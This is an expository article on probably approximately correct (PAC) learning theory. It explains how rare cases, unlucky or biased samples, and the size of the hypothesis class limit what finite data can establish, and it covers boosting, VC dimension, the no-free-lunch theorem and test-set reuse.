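# Learning from finite samples: how rare cases and unrepresentative data limit what machine learning can establish

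## What a random sample can and cannot show

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. The examples are finite, and the rule is then applied to cases that were not among them. A spam filter trained on last year's messages, for example, has to sort this morning's. Researchers in computational learning theory study mathematically how much a finite set of examples can establish about everything outside it. Their standard answer is that the rule will be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The words "probably" and "approximately" allow for two different ways in which examples can mislead.

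Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, illustrated both with mammals in a book review for SIAM News (2013). A person or a program tries to work out what a mammal is from a sample of animals, each correctly labeled "mammal" or "not a mammal". The sample probably contains no platypuses or echidnas, the mammals that lay eggs. So the learner may settle on the rule that a mammal has hair, is warm-blooded, suckles its young, and bears them live. The last condition is a mistake, but a minor one, because the rule misclassifies only platypuses and echidnas.

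Suppose that, by an unlikely chance, every mammal in the sample is a platypus or an echidna. The learner could reasonably conclude that mammals lay eggs, and would then fail to classify dogs, whales, bats and people as mammals.

A random sample can fail in two ways. It often omits rare cases, as when a sample of animals contains no platypuses, but represents the rest fairly accurately. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, attributes this failure to very rare "corner cases". To be sure of getting those right as well, a learner might have to see every possible case. A sample can also misrepresent the common cases, as when all the mammals in it are platypuses. This hardly ever happens, and Servedio attributes it to poor "luck of the draw". The rule learned from such a sample can be wrong about almost everything, and no method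 of learning from random examples can exclude that possibility.

### Distribution, sample and error

A *distribution*, written D, gives each possible case its probability of turning up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal drawn from D is a non-mammal 50% of the time, a mammal that bears live young 49% of the time, and an egg-laying mammal 1% of the time. These probabilities describe how often a learner would encounter each kind of animal, not how many species of each kind exist. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the paper that started the field, Valiant (1984) intended the distribution to describe how often examples occur in nature.

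A *sample* is the finite set of n cases that a learner gets from D. Learning theorists usually assume that the cases are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each case is drawn separately from the same D. Cases collected by walking along the enclosures of a zoo would not be independent, since the animal after a zebra is probably another zebra. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* also applies the assumption to the cases later used to test the rule.

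A *hypothesis* is a rule the learner may output, and the *hypothesis class* H is the set of all such rules. Suppose the learner records four yes-or-no attributes (hair, warm blood, suckling, live birth) and considers only rules that are lists of conditions. For each attribute, a rule can require it, forbid it or ignore it, so H contains 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 hypotheses. The correct one requires hair, warm blood and suckling, and ignores live birth.

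The *true error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it is wrong on a new case from D. Its *training error* is the fraction of the training sample on which it is wrong. For example, the rule "anything warm-blooded is a mammal" misclassifies birds. If three of twenty sampled animals are birds, the training error is 15%; if birds make up 20% of D, the true error is 20%. The learner can calculate the training error from the sample, but not the true error, because D is unknown.

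Suppose a simple learner sees twenty animals, ten of them mammals, and keeps every condition that all ten mammals meet. A single platypus among the ten would make it drop live birth as a condition. But only one mammal in fifty lays eggs, so the chance that none of the ten does is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In that case the learner requires live birth, with a training error of zero and a true error of 1%. The chance that all ten lay eggs is (1/50)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. The learner would then require eggs, again with a training error of zero, but with a true error of 49%.

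A rule that scores perfectly on the sample may be good or terrible. The only reason to expect a good one is that samples leading to a terrible one are very improbable.

### Marbles in an urn

In a 1984 paper, Leslie Valiant built a theory of learning on odds of this sort. E. Mark Gold and Vladimir Vapnik, among others, had already developed mathematical models of learning. According to Servedio, Valiant's theory was new in requiring both the amount of data and the amount of computing to stay within practical bounds.

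Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Valiant's 1984 model differs slightly from today's PAC model. If the task is to recognise mammals, Valiant's learner sees only mammals as examples but can ask whether any given animal is a mammal. It must produce a rule that never admits a non-mammal, though the rule may miss a few mammals. The live-birth rule would pass, because it misses platypuses but admits no non-mammals. A PAC learner sees examples of both mammals and non-mammals, and its rule may make both kinds of mistake, admitting some non-mammals and missing some mammals. Valiant's *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), the book Davis was reviewing, applies the theory to evolution and human thought for general readers.

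The 1984 paper uses the example of an urn of marbles, where the learner has to find out from a small random sample which kinds of marble the urn holds. The book returns to the example in a section headed "Induction in an Urn". A version with a hundred draws and at most five kinds of marble needs only school arithmetic. The urn is so large that removing a hundred marbles makes no noticeable difference to the mix, and the share of each kind is unknown. The problem is to work out how much of the urn belongs to kinds that have appeared in the sample.

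A single random draw misses a kind whose share is above 5% with probability below 0.95, so a hundred independent draws all miss it with probability below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or just under 0.6%. At most 19 kinds can be that common. Adding their chances of being missed can only overstate the chance that the sample lacks at least one of them, so that chance is below 19 times 0.6%, or about 11%. The sample therefore has at least an 88% chance of including every kind with a share above 5%.

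In that case, each kind missing from the sample makes up at most 5% of the urn. At least one kind has appeared, so at most four are missing, and together they make up at most 20% of the urn. The kinds in the sample therefore make up at least 80%.

The 97% is the "probably". It concerns the hundred draws: about 3% of such samples, at worst, are bad enough to break the conclusion. The 80% is the "approximately", and it concerns the next marble, which may belong to an unseen kind up to a fifth of the time even when the sample was a good one. In the usual notation the failure probability δ is 3% and the error tolerance ε is 20%. (Davis's review has the two Greek letters the other way round.)

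Both figures are worst cases, because the learner has no way of knowing the shares and the argument has to hold whatever they are. In an urn with one kind at 80% and four at 5% each, the hundred draws would miss a given rare kind only about 0.6% of the time, and more than 97% of samples would contain all five kinds.

Valiant's own version is more demanding. The urn holds S kinds of marble, and the kinds missing from the sample should make up no more than 1% of the urn, with a probability above 99%. He counts a draw as a success when it produces a kind not seen before. As long as the unseen kinds make up at least 1% of the urn, every draw has at least a 1% chance of success, whatever happened earlier. If they still make up 1% at the end, there have been fewer than S successes, since there are only S kinds to find. That becomes very improbable as the number of draws grows. Valiant proves that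 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where 1/h is both the share of the urn that may stay unseen and the allowed chance that the sample misses more than that. With h = 100, this is about 1,920 draws for five kinds and 10,920 for fifty.

Here a single number, h, sets both tolerances. It does the same in Valiant's definition of learning, though he notes that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later writers use two, δ and ε.

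### What the urn must be like

The argument needs two assumptions about the urn, and the draws themselves supply neither.

One assumption is that the urn does not change. Suppose that after the hundredth draw somebody doubles the contents by adding marbles of a new kind. The kinds in the sample made up at least 80% of the old contents, but are guaranteed to make up only 40% of the new ones. The arithmetic was correct and the sample was good, but they described the urn before the change. Valiant includes this limit in his account of learning, writing that one should not expect good generalization if the world suddenly changes. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

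The other assumption is that the urn holds only a few kinds of marble. Both the 3% and the 20% in the calculation depend on there being at most five kinds, and without that limit the conclusion does not follow. If the urn holds a thousand kinds in equal shares, a hundred draws can include at most a hundred of them, so at least 90% of the marbles are of kinds the sample missed. If every marble is of its own kind, as Valiant notes, a small sample gives hardly any information about the rest. A larger sample would then help only in proportion to its size, so learning what half the marbles are would require drawing half of them.

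For learning in general, the counterpart of limited variety is that the labels must follow some regularity. If a fair coin decided each label, as Servedio imagines, a learner could see a million cases and still predict the next one no better than by guessing. His PAC learner is therefore guaranteed that the correct rule belongs to a known class of fairly simple rules, like the 81 lists of conditions above. Valiant requires only "certain weak regularities" in an otherwise complicated environment, but a learner must be able to find them with the computing time it has. Encrypted messages, for example, follow a definite rule, but a neighbour who intercepts them for months should still learn nothing, because finding the rule would take far too much computation.

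These are strong assumptions, and whether anyone is justified in making them is an old philosophical question, the problem of induction. They require D to stay fixed and the variety to be limited, but they don't require the learner to know D or the shares of the five kinds.

### Unlucky samples and biased samples

People call a sample "unrepresentative" for two different reasons. Servedio uses the word for a sample that came from the right distribution but, by bad luck, gives a false picture of it. Schrier is concerned with the source of the data. In *Probably Approximately Correct by Leslie Valiant*, his review of the 2013 book for philosophers, he says that PAC learning works only if the data represent what one is trying to predict. His example is the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. People have experience with obvious heaps and obvious non-heaps, which does not prepare them for the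 piles in between.

The word "representative" has long been used in different senses. Around 1900 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær argued for studying a population through a part of it, and according to *Sample representation in the social sciences* he thought that well-chosen procedures could yield "miniature populations". A random sample is not guaranteed to be a miniature of its population. *Statistics and language* recounts that by the late 1970s the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller could list nine meanings of "representative sample", all in common use.

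An *unlucky sample* is drawn from the right distribution but happens to misrepresent it, while a *biased sample* is drawn from a different distribution than the one that matters. Statisticians similarly distinguish sampling error from nonsampling error. In *Errors*, Mosteller and Elashoff define sampling error as the gap between what one observes and the long-run average over repetitions of the same measurement. If the source is wrong, the long-run average is also wrong, and repetition only brings one closer to that wrong value.

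Abu-Mostafa uses a bin of red and green marbles in his machine learning lectures at Caltech, and it shows the practical difference between an unlucky sample and an unrepresentative one. A sample can be mostly green when the bin is mostly red, which he calls possible but not probable. If the bin is 60% red, ten random draws give more green than red about 17% of the time, and a hundred draws do so less than 2% of the time. More data therefore makes unlucky samples rarer. But suppose the green marbles lie near the top, the scoop reaches only the top layer, and that layer is two-thirds green. Ten thousand draws will then give an estimate very close to two-thirds green, and the larger sample is worse in one respect because it makes this wrong estimate look precise.

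Davis makes the same point with a distribution of animals in which 99.9% of the mammals are platypuses and echidnas. Ten mammals drawn from it will all be egg-layers about 99% of the time, and a learner will probably conclude that mammals lay eggs. If future cases come from the same distribution, the rule fails on only one mammal in a thousand. If it is applied to ordinary animals, it fails on nearly all the mammals, even though the sample was typical of its source. Ten egg-layers could in principle also be drawn from the ordinary distribution, but the chance is 1 in 10¹⁷.

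Whether a sample is unlucky, biased or good thus depends on where it came from and where the rule will be applied, and a list of the animals in it records neither. In a case this extreme, anyone who knew roughly how rare platypuses are would suspect the source long before blaming chance, but a learner meeting mammals for the first time lacks that knowledge. The 97% from the urn example doesn't help either, because it was calculated from how often random draws mislead. The remaining 3% covers only bad luck, not biased sampling, such as using a scoop that never reaches the bottom of the bin.

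## Probably and approximately correct: the two tolerances

When a sample does come from the right distribution, learning theorists can calculate how large it must be to keep bad luck within a chosen limit. They start from an exact definition of successful learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, put it roughly as follows. A hypothesis class H is *PAC learnable* if there exist a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ), which gives a number of examples, such that

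- for every error tolerance ε and every failure probability δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution D,
- and for every labeling of the cases that some hypothesis in H gets entirely right,

the algorithm, using m(ε, δ) or more correctly labeled i.i.d. examples from D, produces with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε.

The definition fixes the algorithm and the number of examples before the distribution D, so they have to work for every distribution. A learner that wants ε = 10% and δ = 5% can find out how many examples it needs before collecting any. If the distribution came first, the number could depend on D, and a learner that doesn't know D would not know when to stop collecting. Because the definition covers every ε and δ, the learner can choose tolerances as small as it likes, as long as it can collect enough examples.

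As with the urn, 1 − δ is a probability over samples and ε is a probability over new cases. Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview* that because new cases come from the same distribution D as the sample, a case that is unlikely in training must also be unlikely in use. He adds that the learner never has to find the correct rule, even with unlimited data, because a low error is enough.

Valiant's definition also limits the computing time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat that as a separate matter, and the sample sizes below leave it out.

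### Why neither tolerance can be zero

Suppose a learner must find a rule with no error (ε = 0) from 140 examples. Under some distributions, a group of rare cases has a total probability of 1 in 140. The sample misses the whole group about 37% of the time, and the learner then has to guess how to label it. A million examples would not solve the problem, because the definition covers every distribution, including one in which such a group has a total probability of one in a million. The larger sample would also miss that group about 37% of the time.

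A learner could have a failure probability of zero only if it found a good rule from every possible sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a sample that contains a single case, drawn repeatedly. If one animal in ten is a dog, the chance of drawing 140 dogs in a row is 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. Nobody will ever see this happen, but the chance is not zero, and a learner given only dogs cannot tell "mammals have hair" from "everything is a mammal".

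Repetition in a sample is harmless if the repeated case is about as common in D. Suppose 99.9% of D consists of dogs. Then 140 dogs in a row is the normal result (87% probability), but mistakes about all other animals add at most 0.1% to the true error. An all-dog sample can lead to a large true error only if other animals are common in D, and such a sample is then very improbable.

### How many examples are enough

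A short argument gives the number of examples needed for a finite class H. The argument assumes that H contains a correct rule and that the learner outputs any rule with zero training error. At least one such rule exists, since the correct rule makes no mistakes. The learner fails if it picks a bad rule, one with a true error above ε, that fits the whole sample by luck.

1. Take one bad rule. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, considers its "disagreement region", the set of cases that it labels wrongly. This region has a probability above ε, so a single example falls outside it with probability below 1 − ε.
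2. The examples are independent, so all n of them fall outside the region with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. Only then does the bad rule fit the sample.
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H. The chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ.
4. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), this sum is at most |H|e^(−εn). To keep it at or below δ, the learner needs

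 n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

D does not appear in the result because the argument uses only the total probability of the disagreement region, not which cases the region contains or how common each one is.

Suppose the lists of conditions from the mammal example (logicians call them conjunctions) use ten yes-or-no attributes instead of four, so that |H| = 3¹⁰ = 59,049. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or 140 examples. A single rule with a true error of 10% fits all 140 examples with a probability of 0.9¹⁴⁰, about 1 in 2.5 million. Multiplying this by 59,049 gives 2.3%, which is below the 5% limit. Some of the gap comes from the rounding in step 4, and 133 examples would also have been enough.

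Finding a rule that fits the sample is easy here. In the "elimination algorithm" that Servedio describes, the learner starts with twenty conditions, one requiring each attribute to be present and one requiring it to be absent. The learner strikes out the ten that the first mammal in the sample fails to meet, then any others that later mammals fail to meet. Every mammal meets the conditions of the correct rule, so those conditions always stay. The resulting rule is therefore at least as strict as the correct one and never admits a non-mammal.

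The ten attributes allow 1,024 combinations, about seven times the number of examples (140). Thirty attributes allow more than a billion combinations, and *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, from the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, calculates that 752 examples are then enough for ε = 5% and δ = 1%. But if H contains every possible rule on thirty attributes, instead of only lists of conditions, the formula gives almost 15 billion examples, about fourteen times the number of combinations.

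The size of H matters because a learner with more rules to choose from is more likely to find one that fits by luck. Schapire and Luo (2008) describe a classroom demonstration of this in *COS 511*, lecture notes from a Princeton course. Each student guessed the results of twenty coin tosses that the lecturer had made beforehand, ten for "training" and ten for "testing". The student who did best on the training tosses got 20% of them wrong, but got 60% of the test tosses wrong.

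The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of |H|, which is roughly proportional to the number of binary digits needed to give each rule its own number. One more digit doubles the number of rules the learner can consider, and at ε = 10% this requires about seven more examples. Ngo also solves the formula for the error instead of the sample size and finds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most (1/n) ln(|H|/δ). For the ten-attribute rules and a thousand examples, this bound is 1.4%.

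### Cheap confidence, expensive accuracy

The two tolerances enter the formula differently. The learner divides by ε, but only takes the logarithm of 1/δ. For the ten-attribute rules, this has a large effect:

| Error tolerance ε | Failure probability δ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 140 |
| 10% | 0.005% | 209 |
| 0.01% | 5% | about 139,800 |

Making δ a thousand times smaller adds 69 examples. Making ε a thousand times smaller multiplies the whole number by a thousand.

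Raising confidence takes few extra examples because the effect of each one compounds. A rule that is wrong on 10% of cases has a 90% chance of fitting each new example, so its chance of fitting all of them shrinks by a tenth every time. After another 69 examples, that chance is more than a thousand times smaller. Raising accuracy can take many more examples, because a rule that is wrong on one case in ten thousand looks like a perfect rule until one of those cases turns up, which takes ten thousand draws on average.

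The earlier example of egg-laying mammals shows the same thing without any formula for H. Egg-layers make up 1% of D, so a learner needs 299 animals for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a 99.995% chance, which makes a miss a thousand times less likely, it needs 986. But if egg-layers were a thousand times rarer, the learner would need about 300,000 animals for the same 95% chance.

Greater confidence can require many more examples when the error tolerance ε is small, because ln(1/δ) is also divided by ε. At an error tolerance of 0.01%, making δ a thousand times smaller requires about 69,000 more examples, although this increases the total by only half.

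### Repeating and boosting

The two tolerances also need different remedies. Suppose an algorithm produces a good rule only half the time. Servedio outlines a simple way to make it reliable, which comes from *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1988). The learner runs the algorithm repeatedly on fresh samples. The probability that every run fails is 1 in 1,024 for ten runs and about one in a million for twenty.

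The learner must then find out which of its rules is good, so it tests every rule on examples that none of the runs used. It can't rely on training error, because even the rule that mammals lay eggs fitted its own sample perfectly. In Servedio's version, each run aims for an error of ε/2, and the test is large enough to measure every rule's error to within ε/4. A good rule therefore has a test error of at most ¾ε. Any rule with a test error that low has a true error of at most ε, so the learner can choose the rule with the lowest test error.

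This works well for catching rules that are badly wrong. The egg-laying rule has a true error of 49%, so a test on ten fresh animals would expose it 99.9% of the time. The rule that mammals bear live young has a true error of 1%, so it would pass the same test without a mistake 90% of the time.

Repetition does little to reduce small errors of this kind. Most samples of twenty animals contain no egg-laying mammal, so most runs return the live-birth rule, and so does a majority vote among them. Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether any method could turn a slightly useful algorithm into an accurate one, and Kearns argued that majority voting would not. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, found a method that works, now known as *boosting*. It changes the distribution between runs so that later runs concentrate on the cases earlier rules got wrong.

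In Schapire's construction, the algorithm first learns a rule h₁ from examples drawn from D. For the second run, the learner tosses a coin before each example. On heads it draws from D until it finds a case that h₁ gets right, and on tails until it finds one that h₁ gets wrong. h₁ does no better than guessing on these examples, so the algorithm has to learn something h₁ lacks to produce h₂. The third run uses only cases on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and produces h₃. The final rule is a majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃.

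If each of these rules has an error of at most α on the examples it was learned from, the vote has an error of at most 3α² − 2α³ on D. Three voters whose mistakes were independent would do equally well. Ordinary repetition does not guarantee this independence, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. One round reduces an error of α = 40% only to about 35%, but the learner can treat the whole procedure as a new algorithm and boost it again. Further rounds reduce the error to 28%, 20%, 10%, 2.8% and 0.24%.

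In the mammal example, boosting would work almost immediately. If h₁ is the live-birth rule, every toss of tails produces a platypus or an echidna, and the next run drops live birth as a condition. But each tails requires drawing about a hundred ordinary animals before an egg-layer comes up, so ten egg-layers would take about a thousand draws. Schapire's algorithm limits the waiting by estimating the error of h₁ and stopping if it is already small enough. Boosting makes better use of rare cases, but someone still has to collect them. AdaBoost, a later and more practical algorithm by Yoav Freund and Schapire, has the same limit because it gives more weight to the difficult cases in a fixed sample and can't add egg-layers that the sample lacks.

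Boosting also depends on the words "for every distribution" in the definition, because the algorithm has to do better than guessing on the artificial distributions too. Schapire cites a result of Kearns and Valiant that when all cases are always equally likely, an efficient algorithm can learn a certain class of rules slightly better than guessing, but no efficient algorithm can learn it accurately.

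### One number instead of two

It is tempting to combine the tolerances into a single figure, the expected error. This is the average true error over all the samples that the learner might have drawn. Schapire and Luo show that it is at most ε + δ. With probability at most δ the sample is a bad one, and then the error is at most 1, since no rule can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Otherwise the error is at most ε. Together,

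expected error ≤ δ × 1 + 1 × ε = ε + δ.

With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the expected error is at most 15%. Conversely, if the expected error is at most ε × δ, the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ, because a higher probability would push the average above ε × δ. So whatever is learnable by one standard is learnable by the other, but the requirements differ. To guarantee ε = 10% and δ = 5% in this way, a learner needs an expected error of at most 0.5%. Making δ a thousand times smaller requires an expected error a thousand times smaller, just as making ε a thousand times smaller would.

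An average also hides who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose a hundred hospitals each train a diagnostic rule on their own sample, and the average error is 1%. Every hospital's rule might misdiagnose 1% of its patients, always those with the same rare disease, or ninety-nine hospitals might have perfect rules while the hundredth has a rule that misdiagnoses everyone. The hundredth hospital would probably notice on the first day, and a new sample would almost certainly solve the problem. In the first case, patients with the rare disease might be misdiagnosed for years, and a new sample of the same size could easily omit them again. If all the hospitals instead used one rule learned from one sample, a 1% chance of a useless rule would be a 1% chance that all hundred fail at once.

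Valiant's single parameter h also obscures how differently the two tolerances affect the number of draws needed. His proof for the urn also works with separate values for ε and δ, and the bound of 2h(S + ln h) draws then becomes (2/ε)(S + ln(1/δ)). For five kinds of marble, reducing δ from 1% to 0.001% raises the earlier bound of 1,920 draws to about 3,300, while reducing ε by the same amount instead raises it to about 1.9 million.

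### When no rule is perfect

So far, we have assumed that H contains a perfect rule, which is often unrealistic. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of predicting whether a papaya will taste good from its color and softness. If two papayas have the same color and softness but only one tastes good, every rule based on those two attributes is wrong about one of them.

*Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) calls learning without this assumption *agnostic*, because the designer of an algorithm may know nothing in advance about how the labels arise. D now gives a probability to each pair of case and label. The learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose true error is at most ε above that of the best rule in H.

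This guarantee is weaker. If the best papaya rule in H is wrong 30% of the time, an error tolerance of 10% allows the learner's rule to be wrong up to 40% of the time. More papayas can bring the error closer to 30%, but not below it. The learner needs a richer class than H to get below 30%, and a richer class requires more examples.

An agnostic learner can choose the rule with the lowest training error if every rule in H has a training error within ε/2 of its true error. The chosen rule's true error is then at most ε/2 above its training error, which is no higher than the best rule's training error. The best rule's training error is at most ε/2 above its own true error, so the chosen rule's true error is at most ε above the best rule's. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a training error is likely to be from the true error, to show that (2/ε²)(ln(2|H|)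 + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough.

For the ten-attribute rules with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this is about 2,940 examples instead of 140. Higher confidence still requires relatively few extra examples, since making δ a thousand times smaller raises the number to about 4,320. But making ε a thousand times smaller now multiplies the original 2,940 by a million, to about 2.9 billion.

The ε² appears because one mistake is no longer enough to reject a rule. If H contains a perfect rule, the learner can discard any rule that gets an example wrong. Without a perfect rule, it has to tell an error of 30% from an error of 31% by comparing two frequencies that both vary by chance from sample to sample. This variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. A better algorithm would not remove the need for these examples in general. Sutherland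 (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, describes distributions in which the two labels are almost equally likely for rarely seen cases. Any learner then needs many examples of each case to find out which label is more frequent, and a wrong choice still adds noticeably to its error.

The computing time may grow even more than the sample size. The elimination algorithm treats every label as correct, so a single lizard mislabeled as a mammal would make it remove hair, warm blood and suckling from its list of conditions. Kearns and colleagues found strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do the agnostic task, even for simple lists of conditions.

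### Classes with infinitely many rules

The formulas with ln|H| are no use if H is infinite. Suppose the newcomer considers rules of the form "a papaya is tasty if its softness lies between two limits". The limits can be any numbers, so there are infinitely many rules. Yet by Schapire and Luo's argument for such intervals, (2/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough if one of the rules is perfect. At ε = 10% and δ = 5% that is 88 examples, fewer than for the 59,049 lists of conditions.

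The important quantity is how many different labelings the rules can produce. A class H *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labeling them yes or no, some rule in H produces exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H can shatter. For example, the intervals can shatter two papayas of different softness, because one interval contains both, another contains neither, and others contain only the softer or only the harder one. They cannot shatter any set of three papayas, because an interval that contains the softest and the hardest also contains the one in between. Their VC dimension is therefore 2.

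A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that when H contains a perfect rule, the number of examples needed lies between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to constant factors. So d replaces ln|H|, and raising confidence still takes far fewer extra examples than improving accuracy. In the agnostic case, the number is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

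The VC dimension often, but not always, equals the number of adjustable quantities in a rule, such as the two limits of an interval. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class built from sine waves that has only one adjustable quantity, the frequency, but an infinite VC dimension. By choosing a high enough frequency, one can fit any labels on suitably placed points, so a good fit to those points is no evidence that the rule will predict new ones correctly.

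### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that no learning algorithm, however clever, can do without a restricted class H. For any algorithm and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible cases, there are a distribution and a perfectly regular labeling for which the algorithm, with probability at least 1/7, produces a rule with a true error of at least 1/8.

The proof uses 2n equally likely cases, with the label of each fixed by a fair coin flip. The learner sees at most n of the cases, so at least half are new to it. The labels it has seen carry no information about the rest, so whatever it does, it is wrong on the new cases half the time on average. Its expected error, averaged over all labelings, is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼. At least one labeling must then give an expected error of ¼ or more, and this is the labeling the theorem requires.

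The figures 1/7 and 1/8 follow from that average. If an error of 1/8 or more had a probability below 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is 1/4.

Another learner could succeed on the same task, such as one whose class H contains the right labeling and few others. The difficult distribution also depends on the algorithm and on n, so there may be no single distribution on which an algorithm fails for every n. Sutherland also warns against reading too much into the theorem, because it covers all possible labelings, most of which look like coin tosses, while experience shows that some classes of rules work better than others in the real world.

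The same proof works for a restricted class H if H shatters the 2n cases, since every result of the coin tosses then matches some rule in H. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2n cases for every n, so it is not PAC learnable.

Sutherland then adapts the proof to rare cases. Suppose one common case has a probability of 97.5%, a hundred rare cases share the remaining 2.5% equally, and H shatters all 101. A sample of a thousand will on average miss about 78 of the rare cases, which together make up almost 2% of D. If their labels are decided by coin tosses, any learner will get about half of them wrong, so its true error will be about 1%. With a sample of ten thousand, the same argument with rare cases ten times rarer gives an error of about 0.1%. In general, for any algorithm and any n above d/2, some distribution has a perfect rule in H, yet the algorithm's true error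 on it exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with a probability of more than 1%. So no algorithm can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/n for every distribution.

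## How an unlucky sample misleads a learner

An unlucky sample misleads a learner by making bad rules look good. How likely that is depends on how many rules the learner compares.

### One rule, fixed in advance

Take a single rule, chosen before anyone draws the sample. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin, with the rule's true error as the probability of a mistake. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the training error is likely to stray from the true error. For n i.i.d. examples,

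P(|training error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Here ε is the gap between a rule's error on the sample and its true error, not a limit on the true error. The inequality holds for every distribution D. The factor of 2 covers gaps in both directions. Someone deciding whether to trust a rule mainly worries that it looks better than it is, and the chance that it does so by at least ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples and a gap of 5 percentage points, this bound is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. With 2,000 examples, it is about 0.005%.

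In his lecture notes, Bloch first applies Chebyshev's inequality, an older tool that uses only the variance of the training error. It limits the chance of a misleading training error to 10% with 1,000 examples and 5% with 2,000. Doubling the sample only halves this bound, while Hoeffding's bound shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

### A whole class of rules

A learner normally chooses its rule after seeing the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed rule doesn't apply to the rule it picks. The learner needs a sample on which every rule it might pick has a training error close to its true error. Learning theorists call a sample *ε-representative* if the two errors differ by at most ε for every rule in H, the set of rules the learner can choose from.

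This definition of "representative" is precise and depends on H. Each rule in H must make mistakes on the sample about as often as it does on D, but the sample need not resemble D in other ways. The same sample can be representative for a small class and unrepresentative for a larger class that contains the small one.

The chance that at least one rule has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the chances for each rule, 2|H|e^(−2nε²). About 740 examples are enough to keep the gap for one rule within 5 points, with at most a 5% chance of failure. Doing the same for all 59,049 lists of conditions on ten attributes at once takes about 2,940 examples, the same number as for agnostic learning with an error tolerance of 10%.

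A learner that chooses among many rules needs extra examples because it picks the rule with the lowest training error, and that rule's error is likely to be low partly by chance.

### A contest with 20,000 entries

In *Learning Theory*, slides for a course at Harvey Mudd College, Wu imagines a Facebook contest for the best program to tell whether a picture contains a face. The company receives 20,000 entries and scores them all on the same images, which the contestants have never seen. The winner gets 98% right. Facebook already has a program with a true accuracy of 95% and can't risk replacing it with a worse one.

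Suppose all 20,000 entries have a true accuracy of exactly 95% and make their mistakes independently. Each entry has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of scoring 97.5% or more on 1,000 images, and the chance that at least one does is about 64%. That winner would seem to have halved the error rate, although it is no better than any other entry.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a fixed entry's score on 1,000 images overstates its true accuracy by at least 5 points is at most 0.7%. Summing this bound over 20,000 entries gives 135, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With 3,000 images, the bound for each entry falls to e^(−15) and the sum to about 0.6%. The company can then be confident that the winner's true accuracy is at least 93%.

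That is still not enough to replace a program that is 95% accurate. To rule out a gap of 3 points with 99% confidence, the company needs about 8,100 images. The bound on the winner's true error is 29% with 100 images and 4.7% with 10,000, which is just below the existing program's 5% error.

On 1,000 images, where the sum is 135, some entries really may overstate their accuracy by 5 points. If all the entries were guessing at random, about seventeen would, but they would score around 55% and would not win. Scores vary less by chance when the true accuracy is near 100%. An entry with a true accuracy of 95% or less has less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 98% on 1,000 images. Summed over all entries, these probabilities come to about 1.5%, so even 1,000 images would be fairly good evidence for the winner. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound because it has to hold for entries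 of any accuracy.

The company could also test the winner again on fresh images. Because the winner is then a single fixed rule, about 2,560 images are enough for a gap of 3 points at 99% confidence.

### Using one test set many times

The contestants submitted their programs before seeing any scores. Researchers usually see a score, change their program and test it again on the same images, which can make the scores much more misleading.

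Suppose a contestant knows nothing about faces and submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers for a test set of 1,000 images, half of which contain faces. The contestant reverses every list that scores below 50%, then combines all the lists by majority vote. The lists are now right about 51.3% of the time on average on these images, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The final entry scores about 79%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

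If all 1,001 entries had been fixed in advance, summing their Hoeffding bounds would rule out a gap above 7.6 points with 99% confidence. The gap here was 29 points. The contestant built the final entry from the earlier scores, so the sum doesn't cover it. To cover it, the sum would have to include every entry that those scores could have led to.

One remedy is to give contestants less feedback. If each submission gets only a yes or a no, twenty submissions can lead to at most about a million different entries. The required number of images grows with the logarithm of that number, so about 3,700 are enough to keep the gap within 5 points with 99% confidence. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to protect contests by restricting feedback in this way.

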